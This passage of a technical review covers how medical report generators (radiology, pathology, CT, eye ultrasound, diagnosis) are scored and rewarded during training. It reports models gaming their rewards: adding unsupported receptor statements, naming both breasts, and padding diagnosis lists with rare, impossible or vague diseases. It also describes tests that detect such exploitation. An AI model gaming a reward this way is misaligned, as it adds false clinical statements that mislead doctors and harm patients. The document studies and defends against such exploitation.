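Whether this matters for training depends on how often the references are wrong about a particular kind of image. Suppose a program can reliably see a certain type of small nodule. If radiologists mention it in 87% of reports, a perfect comparison gives an average of 0.87 for mentioning the nodule and 0.13 for leaving it out. The occasional omissions add noise, but the program still learns to report it. If radiologists mention it in only 40%, leaving it out earns more, so the program learns to omit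 a nodule that it can see. (The rates are invented.)

Some disagreement among radiologists seems to be systematic. In *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, radiologists at a large specialist hospital agreed closely with a chest specialist on how to categorize lung CT scans (κ = 0.82), but those at smaller hospitals did not (κ = 0.28). In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score*, three radiologists rated how severely COVID-19 had affected the lungs (κ = 0.48), and the more experienced ones tended to give higher scores. A program trained on one hospital's reports may therefore learn that hospital's threshold for calling a finding severe.

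People can also disagree about what a reference report means. In *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports*, lung specialists labelled diseases from the same chest X-ray reports, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.384 to 0.941 depending on the disease and the hospital. So for some diseases, even a perfect comparison may have no single correct reading of the reference to use.

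Collecting several references for each image would help with random errors. If three radiologists independently mention a nodule 87% of the time, at least two will mention it in 95% of cases. But if each mentions it only 40% of the time, a majority will do so in just 35% of cases, so a reward based on the majority would discourage reporting the nodule even more than a single reference would. Counting a finding if any of the three mentions it would raise the chance of including the nodule from 40% to 78%, but it would also let in more false findings. If each radiologist wrongly reports a nodule in 5% of normal images, at least one of the three will do so in 14%.

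Labels based on the image aren't limited to what a radiologist chose to write down, but they still depend on someone reading the image correctly. The edited references that Ramesh and colleagues used correct less. They omit comparisons that a program can't make, but the editors' instructions didn't include looking for missed findings.

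## Pathology reports

A pathologist makes a diagnosis by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides under a microscope. Scanners can turn the slides into digital images far larger than a chest X-ray. A report generator usually cuts each image into thousands of small tiles, converts each tile into a list of numbers and passes these lists to a language model. Only a few of the tiles may show the disease.

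A pathology report on a biopsy may give only the organ, the procedure and the diagnosis. A single word such as "benign", "invasive" or "high-grade" can then determine the patient's treatment, but BLEU and ROUGE-L give that word no more weight than any other.

### One decisive word

Suppose the reference report is "Uterine cervix, colposcopic biopsy; high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion". The standard abbreviation for this diagnosis is HSIL. The lesion is a patch of abnormal surface cells, and "colposcopic" means the doctor took the sample while looking through a magnifying instrument. Doctors often remove high-grade lesions because they can turn into cancer, but they usually monitor low-grade ones. The table compares two invented reports and counts a hyphenated word as one word.

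| Generated report | Diagnosis | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uterine cervix, colposcopic biopsy; low-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion" | wrong | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| "Cervical biopsy: HSIL" | correct | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 |

The wrong report matches seven of the reference's eight words, while the correct one matches only "biopsy".

*PathReportEval* (Singh, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model's report that called a high-grade cervical lesion low-grade. The report still got a METEOR score of 0.43, not far below the averages of 0.53 to 0.56 for the four generators tested on the same collection. Another report correctly described a benign lymph node, but in different words from the reference, and scored 0.01.

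They propose a finding score for pathology, the Clinical Report Quality Score (CRQS). Software extracts fields such as the diagnosis, tumour type and grade from both reports, and the score is

CRQS = (0.3 × coverage + 0.4 × key recall − 0.2 × unsupported − 0.4 × discordant) / 0.7

Coverage is the share of the reference's fields that the generated report gets right, and key recall is the same share for the most important fields. "Unsupported" is the share of the generated report's fields that are missing from the reference or differ from it. "Discordant" is the share of fields present in both reports whose values differ. The score is 1 for a perfect report and can fall below 0 for a bad one.

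CRQS scored the wrong cervical diagnosis −0.07 and the reworded lymph node report 0.91, so it ranked the two correctly. But Singh and colleagues report no correlation between CRQS and pathologists' ratings, and CRQS still counts a true finding as unsupported if the reference doesn't mention it.

### Facts that aren't on the slide

Pathology reports also include information that a program can't get from an ordinary slide, such as how the specimen looked to the naked eye and the results of molecular tests and immunostains. Immunostains use antibodies to reveal specific proteins. In breast cancer, they show whether the tumour has hormone receptors, which helps doctors choose the treatment.

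In *CLASP*, Khan, Sumon and colleagues (2026) measured how much a breast cancer slide with the standard stain reveals about several facts about the cancer. They trained simple classifiers on the slides and calculated the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.93 for lobular cancer, a type with a distinctive appearance, but only 0.69 for spread to the lymph nodes and 0.65 for cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. It was 0.85 for oestrogen receptors, so a slide can contain useful clues about a fact that pathologists establish with another test.

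One response is to clean the reports before training. In *Pathology Report Generation and Multimodal Representation Learning for Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Lucassen, Moonemans and colleagues (2025) worked with 42,512 slides of 19,645 melanocytic skin lesions, a group that includes moles and melanomas. They translated the Dutch reports into English and split the sentences into smaller parts by content so they could select the information they wanted. They also excluded cases whose reports never described the cells or tissue on the standard slides. They were concerned that a model trained on immunostain or molecular results might learn to make statements that nobody could verify from the slide.

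### What the scores of current generators measure

Khan and colleagues retrained several generators on 792 breast cancer cases and tested them on 92 others. They then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to extract seven facts from each report: the tumour type, the status of three receptors, the lymph nodes, the margins and the tumour size. They compared these with the patients' clinical records. Unlike F1, the contradiction rate in the table excludes facts that a report leaves out.

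| Method | BLEU-4 | F1 against records | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoGPT | 0.082 | 0.265 | 0.191 |
| HistGen | 0.087 | 0.201 | 0.161 |
| SlideChat design | 0.079 | 0.209 | 0.197 |
| MI-Gen | 0.127 | 0.259 | 0.108 |
| Language model that never sees the slide | 0.079 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Typical report from the likely hospital | 0.132 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Reference reports | – | 0.515 | 0.052 |

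The language model that was not given the slide wrote the same report for every patient, yet its BLEU-4 equalled that of the SlideChat design and came close to HistoGPT's. The best BLEU-4 and F1 in the table both came from a method that finds the most similar training slide and returns a typical report from that slide's hospital, instead of generating one. But its reports contradicted the records in more than a quarter of cases. MI-Gen had the fewest contradictions, partly because its reports rarely mentioned receptors.

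In pathology reports, BLEU-4 can reward matching a hospital's writing style more than matching the patient's findings. Khan and colleagues took 30 random reports from the patient's own hospital, picked the most typical one, and got a BLEU-4 of 0.135. When they picked from the 30 reports whose findings best matched the patient's, they got only 0.113. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from 92.4% of the slides, so programs can raise their scores by imitating that hospital's style.

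Other systems, such as PathChat and WSI-LLaVA, are language models that write reports or answer questions from pathology images. Testing a published model on this collection can be misleading, because WSI-LLaVA's training data include all 92 test reports and SlideChat's include 75. Khan and colleagues therefore built SlideChat's design around a general language model and fine-tuned it on their own training cases, instead of using the published model.

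Pathologists' judgements would be a better test than a language model's, but a general rating can also understate an important error. *PolyPath* (2025) compares its method with two simpler ones and prints one case of kidney cancer, with two ratings for each report. Both simpler methods wrote grade 2 where the original report had grade 3, and their reports received 4 on both ratings. PolyPath's report had the right grade and received 5 on both.

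The original report writes the grade as "3/4". If that counts as two words, ROUGE-L is about 0.69 for the reports with the wrong grade and 0.88 for the other report, which agrees with the ratings. The better report scores higher mostly because it also covers the adrenal gland and additional findings. Changing its grade from 3 to 2 would lower its ROUGE-L by only about 0.03.

### The REG 2025 challenge

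REG 2025 was a public competition in which 24 teams submitted report generators. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, describe its data, 10,494 slides and reports from hospitals in five countries. The organisers rewrote all the reports in one template and left out information that the slide doesn't show. They ranked the teams by

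score = 0.15 × (ROUGE-L + BLEU-4) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

KEY is the number of clinical keywords the two reports share, divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. EMB is the cosine similarity of the reports' embeddings.

In the cervical biopsy example above, a report that follows the right template but gives the wrong diagnosis could still score about 70% to 80% of the maximum. ROUGE-L is 0.875 and BLEU-4 is 0.5, which together contribute 0.21. If the organ, the procedure and the diagnosis count as one keyword each, the reports share two of four distinct keywords, and KEY contributes 0.20. Assuming an EMB of 0.95, which contributes 0.285, the total is 0.69. If each word were a separate keyword, KEY would be 7/9 and the total would be 0.80.

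Lee and colleagues give scores for a real prostate biopsy in which cancer made up 5% of the tissue:

| Error in the generated report | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives the tumour volume as 80% | 0.975 |
| Gives the wrong Gleason score (how aggressive the cancer looks) and grade group | about 0.73 |
| Says there is no tumour | 0.39 to 0.41 |

They conclude that the score follows the severity of the errors. It does in this case, but the more serious errors also change more of the text. A report that misses the cancer has no Gleason score, grade group or tumour volume that would match the reference. When a serious diagnosis differs from a milder one by a single word, the penalty can be much smaller, as in the cervical example.

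Including keywords in the formula does help. In the second phase of the competition, the teams ICL_PathReport and PathoMozhi had almost the same ROUGE-L (0.858 and 0.857), BLEU-4 (0.678 and 0.682) and EMB (0.979 and 0.978). But ICL_PathReport scored 0.794 on KEY and PathoMozhi only 0.679, so PathoMozhi's reports matched far fewer of the clinical terms. EMB was the least informative part of the formula. It ranged only from 0.78 to 0.98 across the teams in that phase, so it could separate two teams' totals by at most 0.06.

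Lee and colleagues report that this formula's rankings agreed closely with pathologists' opinions in a 2024 pilot competition. They give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the agreement is hard to judge.

The competition was also easier than clinical practice in that the organisers removed cases with an uncertain diagnosis. Even so, the models often gave a definite diagnosis where a pathologist would have given a broader one. Most also reported a rare stomach polyp, which occurred only three times in the training data, as the common diagnosis "chronic gastritis".

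### Training on a reward

The organisers published the evaluation code, so any team could have used the ranking score as a reward. Lee and colleagues describe the methods of 11 teams and don't mention any team doing so. The competition therefore doesn't show what happens when a model is trained on the score.

Several other groups have used reinforcement learning in pathology, often to train models that answer questions rather than write reports. *Patho-R1* (2025) rewards correct answers to multiple-choice questions. *ReinPath* (2026) combines rewards for accuracy, format and semantic similarity, and *PathVLM-R1* (2025) uses grades from GPT-4o. A multiple-choice reward is hard to raise through wording alone, but it doesn't cover a whole report.

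*DiagR1* (2025) trains a model to write reports on the digestive system, using GRPO with separate rewards for the format, the microscopic description and the diagnosis. Because the diagnosis has its own reward, a long description can't dilute it. The format reward matters mainly at the start of training, because it no longer affects the advantages once all the reports in a group have the right format.

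Khan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of exploitation. Their generator, CLASP, plans the length, structure and findings of a report, then writes the text. After training it by imitation, they had it write five reports per slide and rewarded it with the sum of BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L. The last row of the table shows a version that deletes statements about receptors.

| Version | Sum of the three wording scores | F1 against records | Contradiction rate |
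|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.599 | 0.313 | 0.185 |
| After reward training | 0.618 | 0.328 | 0.232 |
| After reward training, receptor status withheld | 0.587 | 0.222 | 0.130 |

Reward training raised the contradiction rate by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 7.2). The model had learned to include what reports usually contain, whether or not the slide supported it. The share of reports that gave a receptor's status rose from about half to 67%, compared with 35% to 39% of the reference reports. The share that mentioned lymph nodes rose from 88% to 95%, compared with 80% of the reference reports.

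This looks like exploitation, because the reward rose while the reports contained more false statements. F1 also rose slightly, but by much less than it varied between training runs. The evidence is limited to 92 patients, and a language model, rather than a pathologist, checked the reports.

Guessing can raise a report's ROUGE-L. Like other F1 scores, ROUGE-L rises when the chance that added text matches the reference is more than half the current score. CLASP's ROUGE-L was about 0.30, so a chance of about 15% is enough. More than a third of the reference reports mention receptors, so a standard sentence about them can pass this threshold even if the result is guessed.

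CLASP also named both breasts in 67 of the 92 reports, although only 12 of the references did. A slide doesn't show which breast it came from, and Khan and colleagues explain that naming both always matches the side in the reference. A simpler version of the generator named both in only 11 reports, but it lacked both the reward training and the planning stage, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase came from the reward.

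The planning stage did keep reports from growing too long. Reports sampled during reward training stayed between 139 and 141 tokens with the planned structure, close to the references' average of 149, but grew to between 181 and 187 without it.

Withholding receptor status lowered the contradiction rate from 0.232 to 0.130. Most of this drop was automatic, because a report that doesn't mention receptors can't contradict the record on three of the seven facts. Withholding also removed the correct statements about receptors, so F1 fell. The sum of the wording scores fell below its value before reward training, so training a policy on the same reward would favour putting the receptor statements back.

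## CT, ultrasound and endoscopy reports, clinical notes and written diagnoses

A chest CT scan shows far more anatomy than an X-ray, so its report is longer and covers more organs. Most of these organs are normal in most patients, so stock sentences make up an even larger share of the text than in X-ray reports. *DiffVP* reproduces a typical normal report from one chest CT collection, and two of its four sentences are "Findings within normal limits".

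### How length hides errors in CT reports

Suppose each sentence of a reference report has seven words, and a program copies the report exactly except for the errors in the table. As in the earlier X-ray example, each denial replaces "a small" with "no".

| Generated report | Error | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, 4 sentences | denies one abnormality | 0.93 |
| CT, 30 sentences | denies one abnormality | 0.99 |
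| CT, 30 sentences | none, but rewords one normal sentence completely | 0.97 |
| CT, 30 sentences | denies five abnormalities | 0.95 |

The CT report with five abnormalities negated scores higher than the X-ray report with one negated. Rewording one sentence about a normal finding lowers the score more than three times as much as negating an abnormality. If BLEU-1 were the reward, the ranking of reports on the same scan would therefore depend mostly on the wording of their normal findings.

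Developers of chest CT generators usually add a finding score. Many use CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans and reports, and a classifier called RadBERT, which is roughly the CT equivalent of CheXbert for X-rays. As *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes, RadBERT gives each of 18 abnormalities a probability, and the score counts an abnormality as present if its probability is at least 0.5.

Scores for wording and scores for findings can disagree sharply. *Unleashing Video Language Models for Fine-grained HRCT Report Generation* (2026) compared several models after retraining them on CT-RATE. CT2Rep beat CT-CHAT on all seven wording scores, but its reports contained only 10.5% of the abnormalities in the references, compared with 37.5% for CT-CHAT. Precision was similar, at 26.4% for CT2Rep and 25.1% for CT-CHAT. A model that wrote mostly stock normal sentences would produce this pattern.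 CT-CHAT wasn't very reliable either, since about three quarters of the abnormalities it reported weren't in the references.

Scores for correct findings in CT reports are also hard to compare between papers. *Unleashing Video Language Models* averages F1 in four ways, which give CT2Rep scores between 10.7% and 14.1%. *CT-AGRG* (2024), which presents a model that predicts abnormalities before describing them, also uses RadBERT labels. The improvements it claims over CT2Rep imply that CT2Rep's F1 is about 36.7%. The choice of average can't explain such a gap, so the two teams probably trained CT2Rep or prepared the data differently.

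RadBERT is also limited because its developers tuned it to CT-RATE. *Large Language Model with Region-guided Referring and Grounding for CT Report Generation* (2024) tests a generator on two collections but gives finding scores only for the one derived from CT-RATE, since RadBERT's labels don't suit the other. For the second collection, it reports only BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. *CTest-Metric* (2026) criticises most CT studies for reusing clinical scores designed for X-rays. GREEN's developers trained it mainly on chest X-ray reports, so *NV-Reason-CT* gives it less weight than the abnormality labels.

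PET/CT needs its own list of findings because scores built for ordinary CT ignore how much of a radioactive tracer each tissue takes up, which helps doctors find and stage cancer. *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation* (2025) reports gaps even in scores made for PET/CT. One leaves out structural abnormalities visible only on the CT part, and another records uptake only as yes or no in five broad regions.

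### Keyword scores for brain CT

*Towards a Holistic Framework for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) presents BrainGPT, which writes brain CT reports, and a score called FORTE. FORTE looks for keywords in four categories: degree (such as "mild"), landmark (a place in the brain), feature (what the image shows) and impression (the diagnosis). It calculates an F1 for each category and averages the four. The keyword list includes synonyms, so FORTE, unlike RadGraph F1, need not penalise "tiny" where the reference has "small".

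Separate categories show a developer which part of the reports is weak, but keywords don't show which size or place belongs to which finding. Suppose the reference describes a large haemorrhage in the left thalamus and mild swelling in the right frontal lobe, while the generated report describes a mild haemorrhage in the right frontal lobe and large swelling in the left thalamus. If FORTE pools the keywords over the whole report, the wrong report gets full marks in every category because it contains the same keywords as the reference.

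In BrainGPT's tests, FORTE and the wording scores mostly agreed. The developers trained four versions of the model with different instructions. The version with the plainest instructions differed significantly from the others in every FORTE category and had the lowest wording scores. The two versions with the most clinical instructions, one based on a template and the other on keywords, were almost equal on both kinds of score.

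Clinicians judged BrainGPT's reports more favourably than its wording scores would suggest. Its best versions had wording scores similar to or lower than those of CT2Rep on chest CT. Yet, according to Huang and colleagues' review, readers could not distinguish 49 of 66 BrainGPT reports (74.2%) from human ones. This is good evidence that the reports were fluent, but weaker evidence that they were correct.

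*CT-Agent* (2025) uses a simpler keyword rule for chest CT. A generated report earns a match if it accurately mentions an abnormal term from the reference, but the paper's description doesn't specify how the rule treats negation. If any mention counted, "no pericardial effusion" would match a reference that reports one. A policy trained on such a rule could also raise its reward by naming all 18 abnormalities in every report, unless it was penalized for naming absent ones.

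### Ultrasound of the eye

In *OBUSight*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful keyword score. Their model writes reports on ultrasound images of the eye, which doctors use when bleeding, for example, blocks their view of the back of the eye. The team considered wording scores insufficient, so two specialist sonographers listed the signs of disease that such reports mention. A program then marks each sign as present or absent in the generated and reference reports. It checks for negation, so it marks adhesion as absent when a report says that none is visible.

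The table gives some of the results. The second hospital used different ultrasound machines and a different reporting style, and its reports averaged 33 words instead of 52. GPT-4o and Hulu-Med are general models that the team did not train on these reports.

| Model and hospital | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBUSight, training hospital | 0.783 | 0.859 | 0.850 | 0.969 | 0.833 |
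| OBUSight, other hospital | 0.133 | 0.406 | 0.798 | 0.912 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o, training hospital | 0.001 | 0.185 | 0.426 | 0.935 | 0.550 |
| Hulu-Med, training hospital | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.034 | 0.992 | 0.065 |

At the second hospital, OBUSight's BLEU-4 fell by more than 80%, but its F1 fell by only 0.07. A developer who looked only at BLEU-4 would conclude that the model had stopped working. BLEU-4 also puts GPT-4o and Hulu-Med at practically zero, although GPT-4o's reports contained 43% of the signs and Hulu-Med's only 3%. (The reports are in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so BLEU also depends on the software that splits the text.)

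However, the team also trained six other report generators on the same hospital's reports, and the seven models, including OBUSight, rank in almost the same order on BLEU-4 and F1, with the same model first and the same three last. This supports the earlier explanation that BLEU can work as a reward when all the reports share a style, because differences in wording then mostly reflect differences in content.

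Like CheXbert's labels, the keyword score leaves out any sign that isn't on its list, and it scores a small retinal detachment the same as a total one unless the list has separate entries for them. The headline AUC of 0.907 is also less impressive than it looks. With yes-or-no labels, AUC is roughly the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that never reported a sign would still get 0.5. Hulu-Med got 0.513.

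The score is also not fully independent of OBUSight's training. Liu and colleagues trained the image encoder on labels from a similar rule-based labeller, so the model was trained to detect much the same signs that the score measures. This probably gave OBUSight only a small advantage, since the best of the other models had an F1 of 0.830.

Two sonographers also rated 200 of the reports against the images, the diagnoses and the original reports. They accepted 74.5% as they were or with minor changes, but considered 10.0% so wrong that a doctor would have to discard them. Most of these described a normal eye as having a posterior staphyloma, an outward bulge at the back of the eye. In the training data, 44.6% of the reports had this diagnosis and 1.6% were normal. Because the typical report in this collection describes a disease, a model that defaults to it reports findings that aren't there,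 whereas a chest X-ray model is more likely to miss real ones.

Such errors can mislead readers. In one case, the images showed classic signs of a detached retina, but OBUSight reported a detachment of the choroid, the layer beneath it. The students and residents who saw its report followed it, but the experienced ophthalmologists did not. On average, though, the model's help made all six readers more accurate, by 7 to 18 percentage points.

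### Endoscopy

Only 5 of the 101 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed cover endoscopy reports. In one of them, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied reports on bronchoscopy, in which a doctor examines the airways with a camera. Experts assessed the quality and accuracy of the generated reports, so the review included the study among the 21 it selected for having clinically interpretable results. The review still rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload.

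Reference reports are a particular problem in bronchoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Endoscopy* points out that bronchoscopy reports vary in their terminology and often don't fully document which airway segments the doctor inspected. If a report doesn't mention a segment, it may have been normal, or the doctor may not have looked at it. A chest X-ray, by contrast, shows both lungs whether or not the radiologist comments on them. A program that writes "all segments normal" after a partial bronchoscopy is making a false statement about the procedure, even if the patient's airways are healthy. If the reference report uses the same stock sentence, neither a wording score nor a list of abnormalities would detect the error.

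### Clinical notes, discharge summaries and impressions

Some clinical texts summarise other texts. A program may write a note from the transcript of a consultation, a discharge summary from the record of a hospital stay, or the impression of a radiology report from its findings section. A developer can then check each statement against the source rather than against another clinician's summary, so a correct statement that the clinician left out need not count as an error.

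Checking each statement against the patient's record catches false statements better than omissions. Suppose the next doctor needs ten facts from the record. One draft gives eight of them and adds a statement that the record doesn't support. Another gives only three, all correct. If the reward is the share of statements that the record supports, the first draft gets 0.89 and the second gets 1, even though the second omits seven of the ten facts. Penalising omissions requires a list of the facts that matter, and clinicians may disagree about what belongs on it. The record can also be wrong, in which case an accurate summary of it repeats the mistake.

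Edit distance, the number of words a clinician changes before signing a report, is another possible proxy score. In a 2024 study by Serapio and colleagues, included in Huang and colleagues' review, radiologists edited impressions drafted by a language model and others from a radiologist.

| Source of the draft | Editing time | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 18.29 seconds | 12.32 |
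| Radiologist | 12.20 seconds | 5.74 |

Edit distance measures part of the work a draft creates for the clinician, which comparison with a fixed reference cannot do. As a reward, however, it would count correcting a false "no" as a one-word change, smaller than removing a clumsy phrase. It also depends on how carefully the clinician reads. Huang and colleagues warn that people check automated suggestions less when they trust them too much. A persuasive draft with a hidden error could therefore score better than an awkward but correct one.

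### Written diagnoses

The clearest account of reward exploitation outside report writing is in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 written pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and requests further tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

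A larger language model, the verifier, finds the position i of the correct diagnosis in a list of n diseases. The reward for the list is

R_d = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and 0 if the correct diagnosis isn't on the list. The constant τ controls how quickly the reward falls with position. The team used 0.8 for cases without test results and 1.5 for cases with them, which gives these values:

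| Correct diagnosis | Reward, τ = 0.8 | Reward, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only disease listed | 1 | 1 |
| First of 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| First of 10 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Third of 5 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Fifth of 10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The formula favours short lists, but lengthening a list from one disease to five lowers the reward much more than going from five to ten, which has almost no effect. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can also magnify the benefit of a lucky guess. If four sampled lists differ only in that one contains the correct diagnosis, that list gets the same advantage whether the diagnosis is first or fifth.

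Hua and colleagues describe two ways models exploited the reward. Some added rare diseases to every case, including diseases impossible for the patient's sex. The team attributes this to unusual cases in the training data, which came from a pathology journal and a teaching website. These sources probably contain more rare diseases than ordinary practice, so guessing one would be rewarded more often than it should be. Models also gave vague categories that fit many diseases, and the verifier accepted them as correct.

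To prevent this, the team subtracted 0.3 from the reward and told the verifier to check for two things:

- A diagnosis that contradicts the correct one or doesn't exist, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer.
- A diagnosis that also fits most of the similar but wrong diseases discussed in the original case report, which suggests that it is too vague.

A flagged list also loses its credit for the correct diagnosis. With τ at 0.8, the score for a list of five diagnoses with the correct one first would drop from 0.71 to −0.3, ignoring a small bonus for useful tests. But the vagueness check requires a reference list of similar diseases, and only 384 of the 959 training cases had one.

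The paper doesn't compare results with and without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown. The sample outputs suggest that it didn't solve the problem. For a woman with Kaposi sarcoma, the trained model listed ten possibilities, eight of which began with "metastatic". They included "metastatic tumor", which is vague, and "metastatic lipoma", which makes little sense because a lipoma is a benign lump of fat. Kaposi sarcoma was not on the list, although the model did name it once a simulated test had found the virus that causes it.

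The team did compare different versions of R_d:

| Reward for the list | Correct diagnosis on first list | Correct final diagnosis | Diseases per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if listed, otherwise 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| Formula, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| Formula, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| Formula, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

When the reward did not penalise extra diseases, the model filled almost the whole list. With both values of τ, the formula shortened the lists by about two diseases and led to more correct final diagnoses. Changing the reward therefore helped, though it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

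These accuracy figures come from three language models other than the verifier, which agreed fairly well with a human expert on 50 cases (κ of 0.72 for the lists and 0.65 for the final diagnoses). However, they were instructed to count a close approximation as correct, with no penalty for long or vague lists. The final diagnosis is a stricter test, because the model can give only one. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 15.2 points higher on the lists and 8.1 points higher on the final diagnoses than a model of the same size trained by imitation. The gain on final diagnoses is harder to attribute to padding, which suggests that the model did get better at diagnosis.

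Padding is the failure most likely to recur across these tasks, because it can raise the score whenever extra text carries little penalty and might match the reference. The safest padding is a sentence reporting normal findings in a CT report, a common disease in an eye ultrasound report, or a vague category in a list of diagnoses. In any of these tasks, keyword scores can lose the link between a finding and its size or location. Developers can avoid errors in the reference more easily when the source is text, because they can check a summary against the record but still need someone to read a scan.

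## Tests that show whether a reward is being exploited

A rising reward alone doesn't show that the reports are improving. Before training, a team can test how known errors change the score and how often the policy already writes text that scores too high. During training, the team can swap the images and track mistakes that the reward doesn't measure.

### Inserted errors

The simplest test needs only the score and a few hundred correct reports:

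1. Copy each report and insert one serious error. Swap "left" and "right", delete a "no", change "small" to "large", or remove a finding.
2. Make a second copy with a harmless change of about the same length, such as "tiny" instead of "small".
3. Score both copies against the original, and count how often the copy with the error scores at least as high as the harmless one.

This count is more useful than the average scores because GRPO depends on how reports rank within a group. The two changes should be similar in length because longer edits lower most scores regardless of what the edits mean. This effect was a problem in the planted-error test by Li and colleagues.

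Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, ran a version of this test on 440 MIMIC-CXR studies. For the harmless changes, they removed a sentence without findings, such as one about calling a nurse, or replaced a word like "the" with a placeholder. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Score | Harmless sentence removed | Finding removed | Filler word replaced | Wrong location | Wrong severity |
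|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CheXbert | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| VLScore | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

BLEU-4 was 0.95 whether the changed word was "the" or the location of a finding. CheXbert and RadGraph F1 both fell when a finding was missing. When the location or severity was wrong, only RadGraph F1 fell noticeably, and the drop was small.

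VLScore, which Dawidowicz and colleagues propose, did best. It uses a model trained to match X-rays with their reports, which turns the image, the reference and the generated report into three points. The score depends on the area T of the triangle between them:

VLScore = max(1 − T/C, 0)

The constant C is 890, the largest area in ReXVal. On ReXVal, VLScore had a τ of 0.718 with the radiologists' error counts, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph F1. VLScore's result may be somewhat too high, because Dawidowicz and colleagues also compared several formulas and matching models on the same 200 reports.

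VLScore could still be a risky reward. If the image, the reference and the generated report lie on one line, the triangle they form has no area, so a report could be far from both the image and the reference and still score 1. Such reports are unlikely to arise by chance, but a policy trained on VLScore might find them. A copy of the reference also scores 1 whatever the image shows, so the score doesn't penalise errors copied from the reference.

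Dawidowicz and colleagues ran a harder test of harmless changes by comparing 207 normal reports with a standard normal report that was worded differently. The average scores were 0.15 for BLEU-4, 0.23 for RadGraph F1 and 0.85 for VLScore.

A team that doesn't want to write its own errors can start from an existing set. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to insert three errors into each report, chosen from 12 types that include false negations, wrong locations and repeated sentences. A clinician judged 83 of 100 altered reports plausible. Rao and colleagues suggest using such reports to test scores, but they don't measure how far any score falls.

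When a report contains three errors at once, it is hard to tell which one lowered the score. Some reports are also internally inconsistent. In one, the findings place the end of a breathing tube 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides, but the impression places it 4.3 cm above. *CorBenchX* (2025) also criticises the fixed number of errors, and provides a newer set with 7,615 errors of side or orientation.

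Inserting errors into reports shows which mistakes a score fails to penalise, but not which ones a policy will learn to make. The team should also insert text that could raise the score without improving the report, such as a repeated sentence, a few safe normal statements or a string of keywords.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes writes by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which flaw in a language-model judge a policy will exploit first. For each suspicious pattern, they calculate its exposure:

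exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

They measured the last factor, the judge's false-positive rate, by submitting each pattern, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:", as the answer to 471 maths problems. They used 4,000 of the policy's answers to measure how often it wrote each pattern.

A team could do the same for a judge of medical reports. The numbers in this example are invented and are based on 256 reports per training step.

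| Pattern | Share of reports | Share the judge overrates | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of keywords | 0.01% | 90% | 0.02 |
| Repeated normal finding | 5% | 30% | 3.84 |
| Vague diagnosis | 2% | 50% | 2.56 |

Strings of keywords fool the judge most easily, but the policy would probably learn to repeat normal findings first, because a policy that has learned to imitate real reports hardly ever produces a string of keywords. This could also explain why the policy that Guo and colleagues trained on RadGraph F1 didn't write them.

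Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction in 36 main GRPO runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 and was the most frequent in two. In these runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

They also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they chose two patterns for which exposure and one of its factors alone gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct all six times. In the other four, they blocked one pattern, and the prediction from exposure was correct in three.

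Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward. A trick that earned one therefore stood out from the other answers in its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. If this carries over to medical reports, exploitation is most likely on images where the policy rarely scores well, which probably include many with rare or multiple abnormalities.

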